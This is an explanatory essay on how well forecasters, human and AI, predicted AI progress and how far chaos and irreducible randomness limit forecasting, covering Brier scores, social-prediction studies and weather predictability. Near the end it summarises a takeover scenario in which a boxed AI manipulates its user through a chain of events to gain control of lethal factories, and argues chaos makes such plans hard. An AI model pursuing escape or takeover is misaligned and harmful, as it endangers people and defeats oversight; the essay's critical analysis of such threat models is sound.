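In September 2026 an AI solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that the result shows the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can sometimes "blow up".

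Few forecasters had expected this so soon. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI solving a problem of this kind was about 2054. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock, Karger and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 339 experts, whose median forecast was a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve such a problem by 2040. In one snapshot of Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), the median was December 2035, but there were only 17 forecasters, and the question had the stricter condition that a journal publish the proof. In the summer of 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten, top human and AI forecasters still gave a 5% chance that it would happen that year.

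In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI researchers and other experts had also underestimated it, but by less. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised in six months tended to arrive in six to 18 months.

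| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

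Todd's forecasts on the first two tests were higher than most other people's. The pattern also predates his 18-month period. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025.

Some forecasts were much more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual result was 40.7%. Forecasters were also about right on a test of AI research skills, but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking. Todd adds that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment yet. Overall, actual progress was 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, a scenario of unusually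 fast progress. Even so, the scenario predicted too little revenue, with the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

People have also expected too much of AI, especially of its effects on jobs. In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton predicted that computers would replace radiologists within about five years. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), an opinion piece against heavy AI regulation, quotes his explanation for why this didn't happen. He said that cheaper readings led hospitals to do more scans, and that he had based his picture of the profession on one former student who only read scans and never talked to patients. Hinton was roughly right that computers would learn to read scans, but he misjudged how hospitals would use the technology.

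Superforecasters earned their reputation by beating specialists on ordinary geopolitical questions, but they did worse than specialists on a technology that was changing quickly. A system that tops a forecasting leaderboard could have the same weakness. That would be a problem for anyone hoping to profit from its forecasts, because a better forecast would be worth a lot of money during rapid technological change.

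### One large miss, or the wrong method?

Astral Codex Ten gives two explanations for the failures. The first is that the forecasters were unlucky. Forecasts about AI tend to succeed or fail together because they all depend on how fast the field moves. If twenty AI milestones each had a 5% chance and were independent, we would expect about one to happen. If they all depended on the same speed of progress, usually none would happen, but one time in twenty they all would. A long list of misses might therefore count as little more than one miss. If so, forecasters should expect AI progress to fall back towards their estimates.

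The second explanation is that the forecasters used a method that doesn't suit AI. Good forecasters usually start with a base rate, meaning how often similar things have happened before, and adjust it slightly for present circumstances. That works badly for something that is improving fast. The Millennium Prize forecast illustrates the problem, whether or not anyone reached it this way. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems in the 26 years since the prizes began, or about 4% a year, close to the 5% that forecasters gave. Meanwhile, AI's score on FrontierMath rose from 40% to 94% in nine months.

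The second explanation fits the evidence better. Bad luck can account for many misses at once, but the forecasters of summer 2026 had already seen AI beat expectations at the Olympiad and on several benchmarks, and their forecasts were still too low. Todd also identifies two specific mistakes of his own. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also missed that, on a steady logarithmic curve, going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. He corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and says his forecasts then became more accurate, which shouldn't happen if the problem was only luck. However, this is one person's account of his own record, and the first explanation could still be partly right.

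Forecasters who follow trends still need judgment, because they have to decide which trend to follow and when it will end. It is also hard to get an AI forecaster to exercise this judgment on request. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts told Astral Codex Ten that if they ask one to assume very fast AI progress, it raises its estimates on every AI question without really working out what would follow.

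## How far above today's best could a forecaster get?

Forecasters made some avoidable mistakes about AI progress, so even the best of them don't make full use of the available information. It is much harder to say how much better a forecaster could do. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), a paper on training language models to forecast, accepts that there is a limit to how predictable social systems are but treats that limit as unknown. AI systems have only just matched the best humans, so their record can't yet show how far above the human level a forecaster could get.

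### What a Brier score can and can't reveal

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split a Brier score into three parts. First, put all the forecasts that gave the same probability into one group. *Reliability* is the average squared gap between the probability given in each group and the share of its events that happened. It measures bad calibration, so despite the name a low value is good. *Resolution* is the average squared gap between the share of events that happened in each group and the share that happened overall. It is high when a forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones. *Uncertainty* is *b*(1 − *b*), where *b* is the overall share, and it depends only on the questions. Then:

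Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

*Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves and colleagues, 2010) has the figures to work this out for American football. Home teams won 58% of games, so uncertainty is 0.58 × 0.42, or 0.244.

| Forecast of a home win | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always 58% | 0.0004 | 0 | 0.244 |
| Formula based on recent wins | 0.0004 | 0.020 | 0.224 |
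| Poll of casual online workers | 0.010 | 0.032 | 0.221 |
| Las Vegas betting market | 0.0004 | 0.029 | 0.215 |

The online workers, who earned three cents a forecast, separated likely winners from likely losers about as well as the market did. But their probabilities were typically off by ten percentage points, and that cost them most of their advantage over the formula. (The poll covered only one season, so its figures are the least certain.)

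Murphy's uncertainty is the error of a forecaster who knows only how often home teams win. The market removed about 12% of it, so it is not the same as irreducible uncertainty.

The table doesn't show how much of the rest is irreducible. Suppose a weighted coin that favours the home team 58% of the time decides every game in one football league. In a second league, secret injuries decide every game, and the team doctors know about all of them. Somebody who always gives the home team a 58% chance is well calibrated and scores 0.244 in both leagues. Nobody can do better in the first league, but a doctor could get a perfect score of zero in the second. To tell the two leagues apart, we have to find a forecaster who does better, or replay the same games and see whether the results change. If nobody has done better so far, that is only weak evidence that nobody can.

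### The prediction of a low ceiling

In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They are most confident that it will not outperform teams of humans with simple automated tools. They think machines far surpass people at chess because people are too slow, and that few real-world tasks depend so much on speed. They expect that trained humans are already close to the limit of forecasting accuracy and that most of the remaining error is irreducible.

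Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their prediction needs tightening, because it is unclear how much allowance to make for minor human failings such as poor calibration. In Murphy's terms, an AI that beat human teams only on reliability would be correcting poor calibration, which Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly say they had allowed for. Much higher resolution would require knowledge of the world that the human teams lacked, and would refute the prediction.

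The essay asserts that the irreducible error is large but doesn't measure it. Still, Scott Alexander, who disagrees with the pair about most things, wrote in Astral Codex Ten that he had thought about this prediction longer than any of their others and had not found a decisive refutation.

### Markets against simple formulas

Market prices should already reflect most of what traders know, so if a market barely beats a simple formula, there may be little left to know. Goel and colleagues tested this on more than 7,000 football games, nearly 20,000 baseball games and 97 films.

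Their football formula starts with the home team's 58% chance of winning and adds half the difference between the two teams' winning percentages over their last 16 games. A home team that has won 12 of 16 has about a 70% chance against a visitor that has won eight. The formula ignores injuries, weather and everything else about the game. When they used the same methods to predict the final points difference, the market's typical error was 13.3 points and the formula's was 13.7, a difference of only 3%. The market was 1% better than the average forecast in an online contest for football fans. In baseball, the market and the formula were even closer.

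The film comparison was between the Hollywood Stock Exchange, a play-money market, and a model that used the number of screens showing a film and the number of web searches for it in the week before release. The market's error in predicting opening-weekend takings was 6% smaller than the model's, measured on a logarithmic scale. The market was typically wrong by a factor of about 1.9 and the model by a factor of about 2.0. A forecaster who predicted the average takings for every film would have been wrong by a factor of nearly seven.

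This is good evidence that extra effort brings rapidly diminishing returns, at least with the information and methods of 2010. It is weaker evidence of a ceiling, since the market and the formula could both be missing the same things. The 3% also depends on the measure used. By the figures in the table, the market's resolution is nearly 50% higher than the formula's. Both figures are correct, and they differ so much because football forecasts still contain a lot of error that nobody has managed to remove.

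### Replaying the same events

Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts came much closer to replaying the games in their 2006 Music Lab experiment. On a website, 14,341 visitors could listen to any of 48 songs by little-known bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The rest went at random into one of eight "worlds", where they could see how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every world started with the same songs and no downloads. If quality alone determined success, the songs would have ranked nearly the same in all eight worlds.

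They came out quite differently. The song "Lockdown", by 52metro, ranked 26th among visitors who couldn't see any download counts. It came first in one of the worlds and 40th in another. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but songs in between could end up almost anywhere. When the researchers made the counts more prominent by listing the songs in order of popularity, success became more unequal and less predictable.

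So even a perfect judge of the songs could not have predicted which would win in a given world. Someone who knew every visitor's taste and order of arrival might have done better, but nobody can get that information. *Predictive Analysis for Social Processes I* (2009) argues more generally that predicting such a process requires considering how people influence one another as well as the product's own qualities.

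A forecaster who waits can do much better, because early downloads show which songs are becoming popular. The best achievable accuracy therefore depends on when the forecast is made. Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, call the use of early results "peeking". A film's opening weekend is a good guide to its total takings, but a studio has to decide which film to make long before then.

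Martin and colleagues tried to predict how many times people would share a link on Twitter, using only information available beforehand. They trained statistical models on the first three weeks of tweets from February 2015 and tested them on the last week. The full dataset had 852 million tweets by about 51 million users. They measured accuracy with R², the share of the variation in outcomes that a model accounts for, where 0 means no better than guessing the average and 1 means perfect prediction.

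| Information given to the model | R² |
| --- | --- |
| Content of the link, including its past success | Below 0.05 |
| Basic facts about the user, such as number of followers | Nearly 0.2 |
| The above plus the user's past success | 0.42 |
| The same, on the tweets with the fullest data | 0.48 |

The user's past success alone predicted almost as well as all the features combined. Martin and colleagues took this as a sign that much of the remaining variation was random. However, their models included only crude measures of content, namely the website, the subject category and topics inferred from page titles. They had no measure of whether a joke was funny. A modern language model might extract more information from the same tweets, and the researchers acknowledged that better information or methods could raise the score.

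To estimate the ceiling, they simulated eight billion cascades on an artificial network of seven million users, where they could start the same link from the same user a thousand times and see how much the results varied. When every link was equally contagious, a forecaster with perfect knowledge of the starting conditions reached an R² of 0.93. When contagiousness varied by just 15% from link to link, the maximum fell to 0.60, probably because the more contagious links had larger and more erratic cascades. In another version, the forecaster had only an estimate of contagiousness, and raising the error in that estimate from 20% to 30% cut R² from 0.8 to below 0.6.

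The simulated ceiling of 0.60 is not far above the 0.48 that the real models reached, as we would expect if those models were already near the limit. But the simulation greatly simplifies Twitter, and R² is very sensitive to a few huge cascades. Martin and colleagues expected a more realistic model to give somewhat different numbers.

### Why life outcomes resist prediction

The Fragile Families Challenge, described in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020), tested how well researchers could predict the lives of particular people. It gave 160 research teams data on 4,242 American families, with 12,942 variables for each family from a child's birth to age nine. The teams also saw six outcomes at age 15 for half the families and had to predict them for the rest. These outcomes included the child's school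 grades, whether the family had been evicted and whether the main caregiver had lost a job.

The best entries reached an R² of about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. They were only slightly better than a simple model with four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, her marital status, her education, and an earlier measure of the outcome or a close proxy. The teams used very different methods, but nearly all the entries failed on the same families, and even the two entries that disagreed most were closer to each other than the best entry was to the truth.

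For yes-or-no outcomes, this R² is the share of the Brier score's uncertainty that a forecaster removes. The Las Vegas football market scores about 0.12. A reanalysis, *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, warns that such values are hard to compare between events that are not equally common. Only 6% of families in the training data were evicted, so an R² of 0.05 for eviction improves the Brier score by about 0.003.

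Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, later interviewed 40 of the families to find out why the predictions had failed. They chose many children whose grades were far from what the best algorithm had predicted. One girl, whom they call Bella, had a happy early childhood. After the age-nine survey, her father died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed, and Bella dropped out of school. A boy called Charles did badly in the one term that counted because he took his online classes in the basement, where he often played video games. His grades recovered after his mother moved him back upstairs.

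The survey had collected too little information about other families. Lola did better than predicted, perhaps because an elderly neighbour got her ready for school and her grandparents gave her a home. Hennessey had answered in the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, the most negative answer available. In the interview she described physical fights and being thrown out of the house.

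Lundberg and colleagues divide the error into two parts. *Learning error* comes from drawing the wrong conclusions from the data. *Irreducible error* is the variation among people whose recorded data are identical, so it is irreducible only for that set of data. A better questionnaire might have recorded Hennessey's situation, but no questionnaire at age nine could have recorded the death of Bella's father.

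Collecting more variables reduces the irreducible error, but it also gives an algorithm more ways to draw false conclusions. Algorithms in the challenge had only 2,121 families to learn from, and 12,942 yes-or-no variables would allow more combinations than there have ever been people. An AI might overcome this problem by bringing in knowledge from elsewhere, as a human expert would, but the researchers saw no evidence that anyone has the necessary knowledge about people's lives.

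Watts co-wrote the football, music, Twitter and family studies, and Narayanan co-wrote the one on families, so much of the evidence for a low ceiling comes from one circle of researchers. That may have influenced which subjects they studied, but it can't explain the results of the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 teams competed to prove that prediction was possible. The larger problem is that none of these studies is about geopolitics. A forecaster following an election can search for new information every day, and Lundberg and colleagues expect prediction to be easier over very short periods.

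### The case for more room

In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (August 2026), Alexander gives about 70–30 odds that AI will become much better at forecasting than the best humans. He is replying to Daniel Reeves, one of the researchers behind the football study, who still argues that the ceiling on forecasting skill is low.

Alexander's main objection is that sport is designed to be unpredictable. Leagues cap salaries and share out new players to keep teams evenly matched, because nobody would watch games with predictable winners. Even large advances in forecasting therefore look small. Forecasts of football games based only on home advantage had a typical error of 14.5 points. Adding the teams' records, which show how good they are, cut the error to 13.7 points, and the market cut it by another 0.4, half as much as the records did.

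Goel and colleagues had anticipated this. They looked separately at games between a winning team and a losing team, and the market's lead over the formula stayed small. Alexander wasn't persuaded, and the test does have a weakness, because even mismatched teams are fairly close in a league with a salary cap. Films are a better example for Reeves, because nobody designs them to have unpredictable takings. But Alexander points out that the "simple" model already used the number of screens each film would open on, which separates a small independent film from a Disney blockbuster. That number is also partly a forecast, because cinemas give more screens to films they expect to draw large audiences.

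He also compares football with the questions on Metaculus. The football markets' Brier score is 0.04 better than that of somebody who says 50% every time, while Metaculus's professional forecasters do 0.13 better. This shows that the football ceiling doesn't carry over to geopolitics. The comparison somewhat overstates the professionals' skill, though, because many Metaculus questions are about unlikely events. If 35% of the questions resolved Yes, somebody who said 35% every time would already score 0.02 better than somebody who said 50%.

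Alexander then makes three guesses at the best possible score, each by analogy with an earlier advance. On the scale he uses, the average human scores 0, professional superforecasters 35, the best human team 40–50 and a perfect forecaster about 100. To show what the scores mean, he imagines an event that will happen but that a prediction market run by very good forecasters prices at 50%. He then estimates what probability the best possible AI would give it on average.

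| If the best AI beat the best humans by as much as... | Score | AI's average forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| prediction markets beat simple models | 56 | 54% |
| the top forecasting team beats ordinary superforecasters | 65 | 56% |
| the best chess programs beat human champions | 85 | 62% |

These improvements are bigger than they look. Because the AI can't be certain which events will happen, its forecasts will sometimes be above the market's and sometimes below. Suppose it is calibrated, and gives 64% on half of these markets and 36% on the other half. Then 64% of the events that happen will be ones it gave 64%, and the rest will be ones it gave 36%, so its average forecast for the events that happen is 0.64 × 0.64 + 0.36 × 0.36, or about 54%. Even Alexander's lowest estimate therefore implies that the AI's forecasts would typically differ from a good market's by 14 percentage points,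 and that the differences would be justified. This would improve the Brier score on these questions by about 0.02. The highest estimate implies a typical difference of about 24 points and an improvement of 0.06, but that would only lower the score from 0.25 to 0.19, leaving about three-quarters of the error.

Alexander himself says the estimates are very rough. His scale is logarithmic, which in theory compresses the differences he is trying to measure, although most of the compression happens at scores below zero. He placed several of the reference points by back-of-the-envelope arithmetic, increasingly with help from AI. His score of 50 for Samotsvety, the top forecasting team, comes from the team's own account of its record. One of his reviewers thought 40 would be more realistic, which would lower the second estimate from 65 to 45 and the third from 85 to about 55.

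A deeper problem with the chess analogy is that forecasters are limited by irreducible uncertainty as well as skill, and that uncertainty might stop an AI long before it gained the equivalent of three pawns. In chess, both players can see the whole board and nothing is random, so the gap between a champion and perfect play is entirely a matter of skill. Alexander uses chess only to estimate how far top humans tend to fall short of the best possible performance, but we can't infer that distance from chess for a field where luck plays a part.

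Dan Schwarz, the chief executive of FutureSearch, also expects a lot of room above the human level. In The Transcript Desk's interview *AI Superforecasters Are Here*, he predicted that AI systems would find patterns that people can't see, and that their explanations would become harder to follow as their forecasts got better, though he admitted he couldn't prove it. He also said that human superforecasters tend to disagree and think their own work is close to optimal. Both sides have a financial interest in their answer, since Schwarz sells machine forecasts and superforecasters sell their own.

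### Telling a plateau from continued progress

Alexander expects early signs within a year and a decisive answer within two. He estimated that the best AI systems scored about 31 on his scale in July 2026 and were gaining 0.9 points a month. At that rate they would reach about 42 by July 2027 and 53 by July 2028. If they are still in the high thirties by then, Narayanan and Kapoor will look right. A score above 50 would put AI beyond the best human team and would be very hard to reconcile with their prediction. It still wouldn't show which of the three analogies was best, because even the lowest ceiling they imply is 56.

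The contests will have to measure small differences more precisely. Combining six seasons of FutureEval the size of the summer one, or about two years' worth, would reduce its margin of error from about six points to about 2.5. If the professionals gave an event a 70% chance, a lead of 2.5 points would mean the bots gave it about 72%. A smaller advantage could go unnoticed.

The human baseline also needs to be current. Alongside its new superforecaster round, the Forecasting Research Institute planned to add quantile questions, which ask for a range of possible values and not just a yes or no. Good Judgment reasonably objects that another one-off round would also go out of date. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is about teams of trained humans, so AI systems should be tested against current teams that can discuss and update their forecasts. For scale, *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of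 several analyses, puts superforecasters 0.02 Brier points ahead of the leading language model in October 2025. If AI systems led such teams by 0.02 for several rounds in a row, better calibration alone would be unlikely to explain it.

The scores could level off before they reach the ceiling. AI systems might all miss the same things because they learn from similar text, much as the entries in the Fragile Families Challenge resembled one another. A simple check is to average the AI forecasts with those of the human teams. If the average reliably beats both, neither has reached the ceiling, because no combination can be expected to improve on a forecaster that uses all the available information perfectly.

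Another check is whether more research still improves forecasts. According to Schwarz, using more computing power on a broad research question began to produce better answers, not just longer ones, only in early 2026. His company also found that leading models often missed politicians' motives, such as the need to pass a bill before a summit to avoid losing face. As long as people can still point to mistakes like that, the models have room to improve.

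## What does chaos make unpredictable?

Even a forecaster that understands a chaotic system perfectly can predict it only so far ahead, because tiny errors in measuring the present grow exponentially. This differs from an error such as overlooking a politician's motives, which an AI forecaster can learn to correct. The weather is the best-measured example of chaos. Day-to-day forecasts are useful for about ten days, and the usual estimate of the limit is about two weeks. It is much less clear whether economies are chaotic, or whether a limit on forecasting also limits power.

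### How small errors grow

A chaotic system can follow fixed rules, with no randomness, and still develop very differently from two nearly identical starting points. This property is called sensitive dependence on initial conditions. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz found it in three equations for a layer of fluid heated from below (*Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, 1963). To explain it, he used a simpler rule that generates a sequence of numbers between 0 and 1. If the current number is below one half, the next number is twice the current one. If it is above one half, the next number is 2 minus twice the current one.

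Suppose the sequence really starts at 0.310 but a forecaster measures 0.311.

| Step | True value | Forecast | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.310 | 0.311 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.760 | 0.756 | 0.004 |
| 4 | 0.960 | 0.976 | 0.016 |
| 6 | 0.160 | 0.096 | 0.064 |
| 8 | 0.640 | 0.384 | 0.256 |

The forecaster knows the rule and makes no arithmetic mistakes, but the error doubles at every step. After eight steps, the forecast is little better than a guess.

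The Lyapunov exponent, written λ, is the average rate at which small errors grow. An initial error of δ becomes roughly δe^(λt) after time t. In a chaotic system λ is positive. In Lorenz's number rule it is ln 2, or about 0.69 per step, because the error doubles each time. Now let Δ be the size of error that ruins the forecast. Setting δe^(λT) equal to Δ and solving for T gives the prediction horizon:

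T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

The initial error δ is inside the logarithm, so measuring *k* times more precisely adds only (ln *k*)/λ to the horizon. If errors double every day, measuring a thousand times more precisely adds ten days, and a million times adds twenty. Laplace's demon has no such limit because it knows the present exactly, so δ is zero and the horizon is infinite. A real superintelligence might reduce δ by designing better instruments or drawing better conclusions from existing ones, but it couldn't reduce λ by thinking, because λ is a property of the system.

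The formula is an approximation that works only while errors are small. Because λ is an average, some starting points are more predictable than others.

### A game of pinball

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, applies this reasoning to a simplified pinball machine. Three disks with a radius of 2 cm stand 5 cm apart on a flat, frictionless board. The player wants to keep the ball bouncing between them for as long as possible.

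A ball that arrives slightly off course hits the disk at a different point, where the surface faces a slightly different way. If the ball is off by δ and the disk has radius R, the surface angle differs by at least δ/R. The bounce doubles that difference, so the actual and intended paths separate at an angle of at least 2δ/R. When the ball reaches the next disk, a distance L away, the paths are at least 2Lδ/R apart. If L is 5 cm and R is 2 cm, that is five times the original error.

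After 12 bounces the error has grown by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million. An initial error the width of an atom has become 2.4 cm, so a ball that should have hit the centre of a disk could miss it completely. By the horizon formula, with λ equal to ln 5, aiming five times more accurately extends the prediction by one bounce.

| Precision of the launch | Bounces before the error reaches 2 cm |
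| --- | --- |
| 0.1 millimetres | 3.3 |
| 0.1 micrometres | 7.6 |
| 0.1 nanometres (about one atom) | 11.9 |

Each launch in the table is a thousand times more precise than the one above it, and buys just over four more bounces.

AI Impacts overstates the quantum limit when it treats the width of an atom as the finest precision possible in principle. It cites Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, by which fixing a ball's position more precisely makes its velocity less certain. For an 80-gram steel ball moving at a metre per second, that principle alone would allow precision millions of times finer than the width of an atom. The microscopic roughness of the ball and the disks would ruin the shot long before the quantum limit mattered. The mistake makes little difference to the argument, because even ten million times more precision would raise the limit only from about 12 bounces to about 22.

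### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

Lorenz concluded in 1963 that nobody could predict the weather in the sufficiently distant future without knowing the present exactly. He said "sufficiently distant" could conceivably mean a few days or a few centuries. Lorenz (1975) later pointed out that the theory shows that predictability eventually decays, but not how quickly.

In Lorenz's 1963 equations, a forecaster can always predict further ahead by measuring more precisely. In 1969 Lorenz proposed that the atmosphere's horizon stays finite however small the initial error. The physicist Tim Palmer (2024) explains why in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*. Errors in the position of a large storm system double about every three days. Errors in the individual clouds inside it double faster, and errors in the small eddies inside the clouds double faster still. Observing the weather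 in finer detail removes some errors, but the smaller ones that remain grow more quickly (in the formula, λ rises as δ falls) and eventually spread to the large scales.

In Palmer's idealised example, a computer model divides the atmosphere into boxes and can forecast large storms seven days ahead. Halving the size of the boxes adds three and a half days, halving them again adds one and three-quarters, and so on. The total approaches 14 days but never passes it.

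Nobody knows for certain that the real atmosphere has a fixed limit on how far ahead it can be predicted. Lorenz's argument depends on how much energy the small-scale motions contain, and if they contain little enough, there might be no such limit. Palmer wrote in 2024 that the limit was also unproven for the Navier-Stokes equations, and connected the question to the Millennium Prize problem that an AI has since solved. The AI proved that solutions can sometimes blow up, but this doesn't by itself show that ordinary weather has a fixed limit.

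Meteorologists therefore estimate the limit by experimenting on computer models. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *What is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, ran the leading European model 20 days ahead from six starting dates, using ten slightly different versions of the initial weather each time. In one set of runs, the differences were as large as the real uncertainty in today's measurements. In the other they were a tenth as large. The results suggested that this tenfold improvement would extend useful forecasts by up to five days, from about ten days to about 15. (A forecast counts as useful if its predicted departures from normal weather have a correlation of at least 0.6 with the actual ones.)

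By day 15, even forecasts that started from nearly perfect conditions differed almost as much as randomly chosen days. In one winter case, northern Europe had a cold spell while most of the United States was normal or slightly warm. One forecast had Europe slightly warm and most of the United States extremely cold. Zhang told Penn State, his university, that the limit was about two weeks on average.

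If cutting the initial error tenfold extends a forecast by five days, errors double about every day and a half. Extending the forecast from 15 days to 20 would then take another tenfold cut, and if Lorenz was right in 1969, even that would not be enough.

The estimate comes from comparing a model with itself, so it will be wrong if errors grow at the wrong speed in the model. Žagar and Szunyogh questioned the method and the experiments, and *Reply to “Comments on ‘What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?’”* (2020) defends both. Durran and Gingrich (2014) found that small errors in large weather patterns may often damage forecasts more than errors spreading up from the smallest scales. That would be encouraging for forecasters, because large patterns are easier to observe.

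Improvements in forecasting within the limit have also been very valuable. Three decades before Zhang and colleagues' study, forecasts were useful only up to seven days ahead. In 2016, five-day forecasts of an Atlantic hurricane's position had a smaller average error than two-day forecasts had in 1990. Zhang and colleagues say these improvements may have saved billions of dollars.

### AI weather models and the missing butterfly

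Traditional weather models solve equations for the motion of the air, while AI models learn from decades of past weather how one state of the atmosphere tends to follow another. *GraphCast* (2022) presented an AI model that could compete with the leading physics-based forecast, and AI models now beat the best physics-based ones on many common measures with a tiny fraction of the computation. One experiment with GraphCast also seemed to predict the weather beyond the two-week limit.

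Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, looked for initial conditions that would have improved GraphCast's forecasts from 732 starting times in 2020. They repeatedly compared each forecast with the actual weather and adjusted the initial conditions slightly. The final adjustments were about as large as ordinary measurement errors, and they cut GraphCast's error at ten days by an average of 86%. For 61 of the starting times, they fitted the initial conditions to 32 days of weather, and those forecasts remained useful for 27.5 days.

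Nobody could have issued these forecasts at the time, because the adjustments depended on knowing the later weather. The 27.5 days also fall entirely within the period that Vonich and Hakim had fitted. They presented the result as proof that such initial conditions exist, and left open whether anyone could find them in advance. The fit was still an achievement, because they adjusted only about 1.6% as many numbers as they were trying to match.

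However, the adjustments might have been correcting flaws in GraphCast more than errors in the measured weather. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same adjusted initial conditions to another AI model, Pangu-Weather, its error at four days fell by only 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. In a November 2026 preprint, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, they also tried leaving the measured weather alone and adjusting GraphCast itself. That cut the error over ten days by 76%, almost as much as the 79% from adjusting the weather. If adjusting either one works about equally well, we can't tell from a good fit which was wrong. Vonich and Hakim now say they are less sure that the 30-day result means the atmosphere is more predictable than people thought, since some of the improvement may be overfitting, meaning that the adjustments matched the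 quirks of one particular stretch of weather.

Another reason to doubt the result is that AI weather models lack the rapid error growth that is supposed to cause the limit. Palmer describes a 2023 test by Tobias Selz and George Craig, who made the initial errors a thousand times smaller than usual. The errors grew very quickly in a physics-based model, as Lorenz's argument predicts, but not in the AI model Pangu-Weather. *Arnoldi Singular Vector perturbations for machine learning weather prediction* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather heavily damps small random errors in its first step. GenCast, an AI model that produces probabilities, may have a related problem. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) cites evidence that GenCast underestimates how fast errors grow at the largest and smallest scales.

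*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces this to the training data, which leave out the smallest and fastest motions of the air. Pangu-Weather has four versions, which forecast in steps of 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours. The 24-hour version gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, and its errors grew slowly. In the one-hour version, errors grew much as Lorenz's argument predicts, but the forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. The one-hour version takes 24 times as many steps, each of which can add a mistake, and this could explain part of the drop. But the researchers found the same trade-off in a simplified artificial atmosphere with known equations. An AI given only that atmosphere's large, slow variables had a Lyapunov exponent about an eighth of the true one, and it forecast those variables better than an AI given all the variables.

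Their explanation is that an AI model trained on coarse data learns the average effect of small motions on large ones, without the errors that the small motions would add. This makes it good at forecasting but poor evidence about the limits of forecasting, because a month-long forecast is easier in a model where errors grow too slowly. In their 2025 paper, Vonich and Hakim suggested instead that small errors may really have little effect on large-scale weather, as they do in the AI models. Forecasts issued in advance would be a much better test than fitting past weather. If such forecasts reliably predicted large weather patterns day by day a month ahead, the two-week estimate would be wrong.

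### Does chaos limit any intelligence?

Heninger and Johnson argue that chaos limits some abilities of any intelligence that must obey the laws of physics. An intelligent machine can have little room to outperform humans because a task is too easy, like tic-tac-toe, or because it is too hard for anyone, like predicting a long series of pinball bounces. They think many important predictions, including some about human behaviour, are too hard for anyone.

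AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) applies this to stories about all-powerful AI. In one, an AI locked in a box says something that makes its user speak in a slightly different tone to the next person they meet, starting a chain of events that ends with the AI controlling factories that can kill everyone. To plan this, the AI would have to predict every link in the chain, and at least one would depend on something chaotic. The people in the chain might also be unpredictable. Chaos among neurons can make errors grow substantially in less than a second, so even a perfect copy of somebody's brain might quickly behave differently from the original. AI Impacts accepts that plenty of human behaviour is still predictable, partly because the relevant parts of the brain may not be chaotic.

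The argument is convincing against plans that depend on a long chain of precise predictions, but much weaker against plans in general, because many don't need such predictions.

Averages can stay predictable even when details don't. Nobody can say today whether it will rain in London on a particular afternoon next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. Someone who has lost track of the sequence in Lorenz's number rule can still predict that about half the numbers will be above one half in the long run. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) says slow processes in the climate system also allow useful predictions beyond about 14 days for certain variables and regions, even though chaos limits forecasts of individual weather systems.

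Many economic decisions require only averages. An insurer can set prices if it knows roughly how many storms to expect in a decade, even if it doesn't know their dates. Heninger and Johnson agree that the statistics of simple chaotic systems are often predictable, but point out that in more complicated systems the statistics themselves can change unpredictably.

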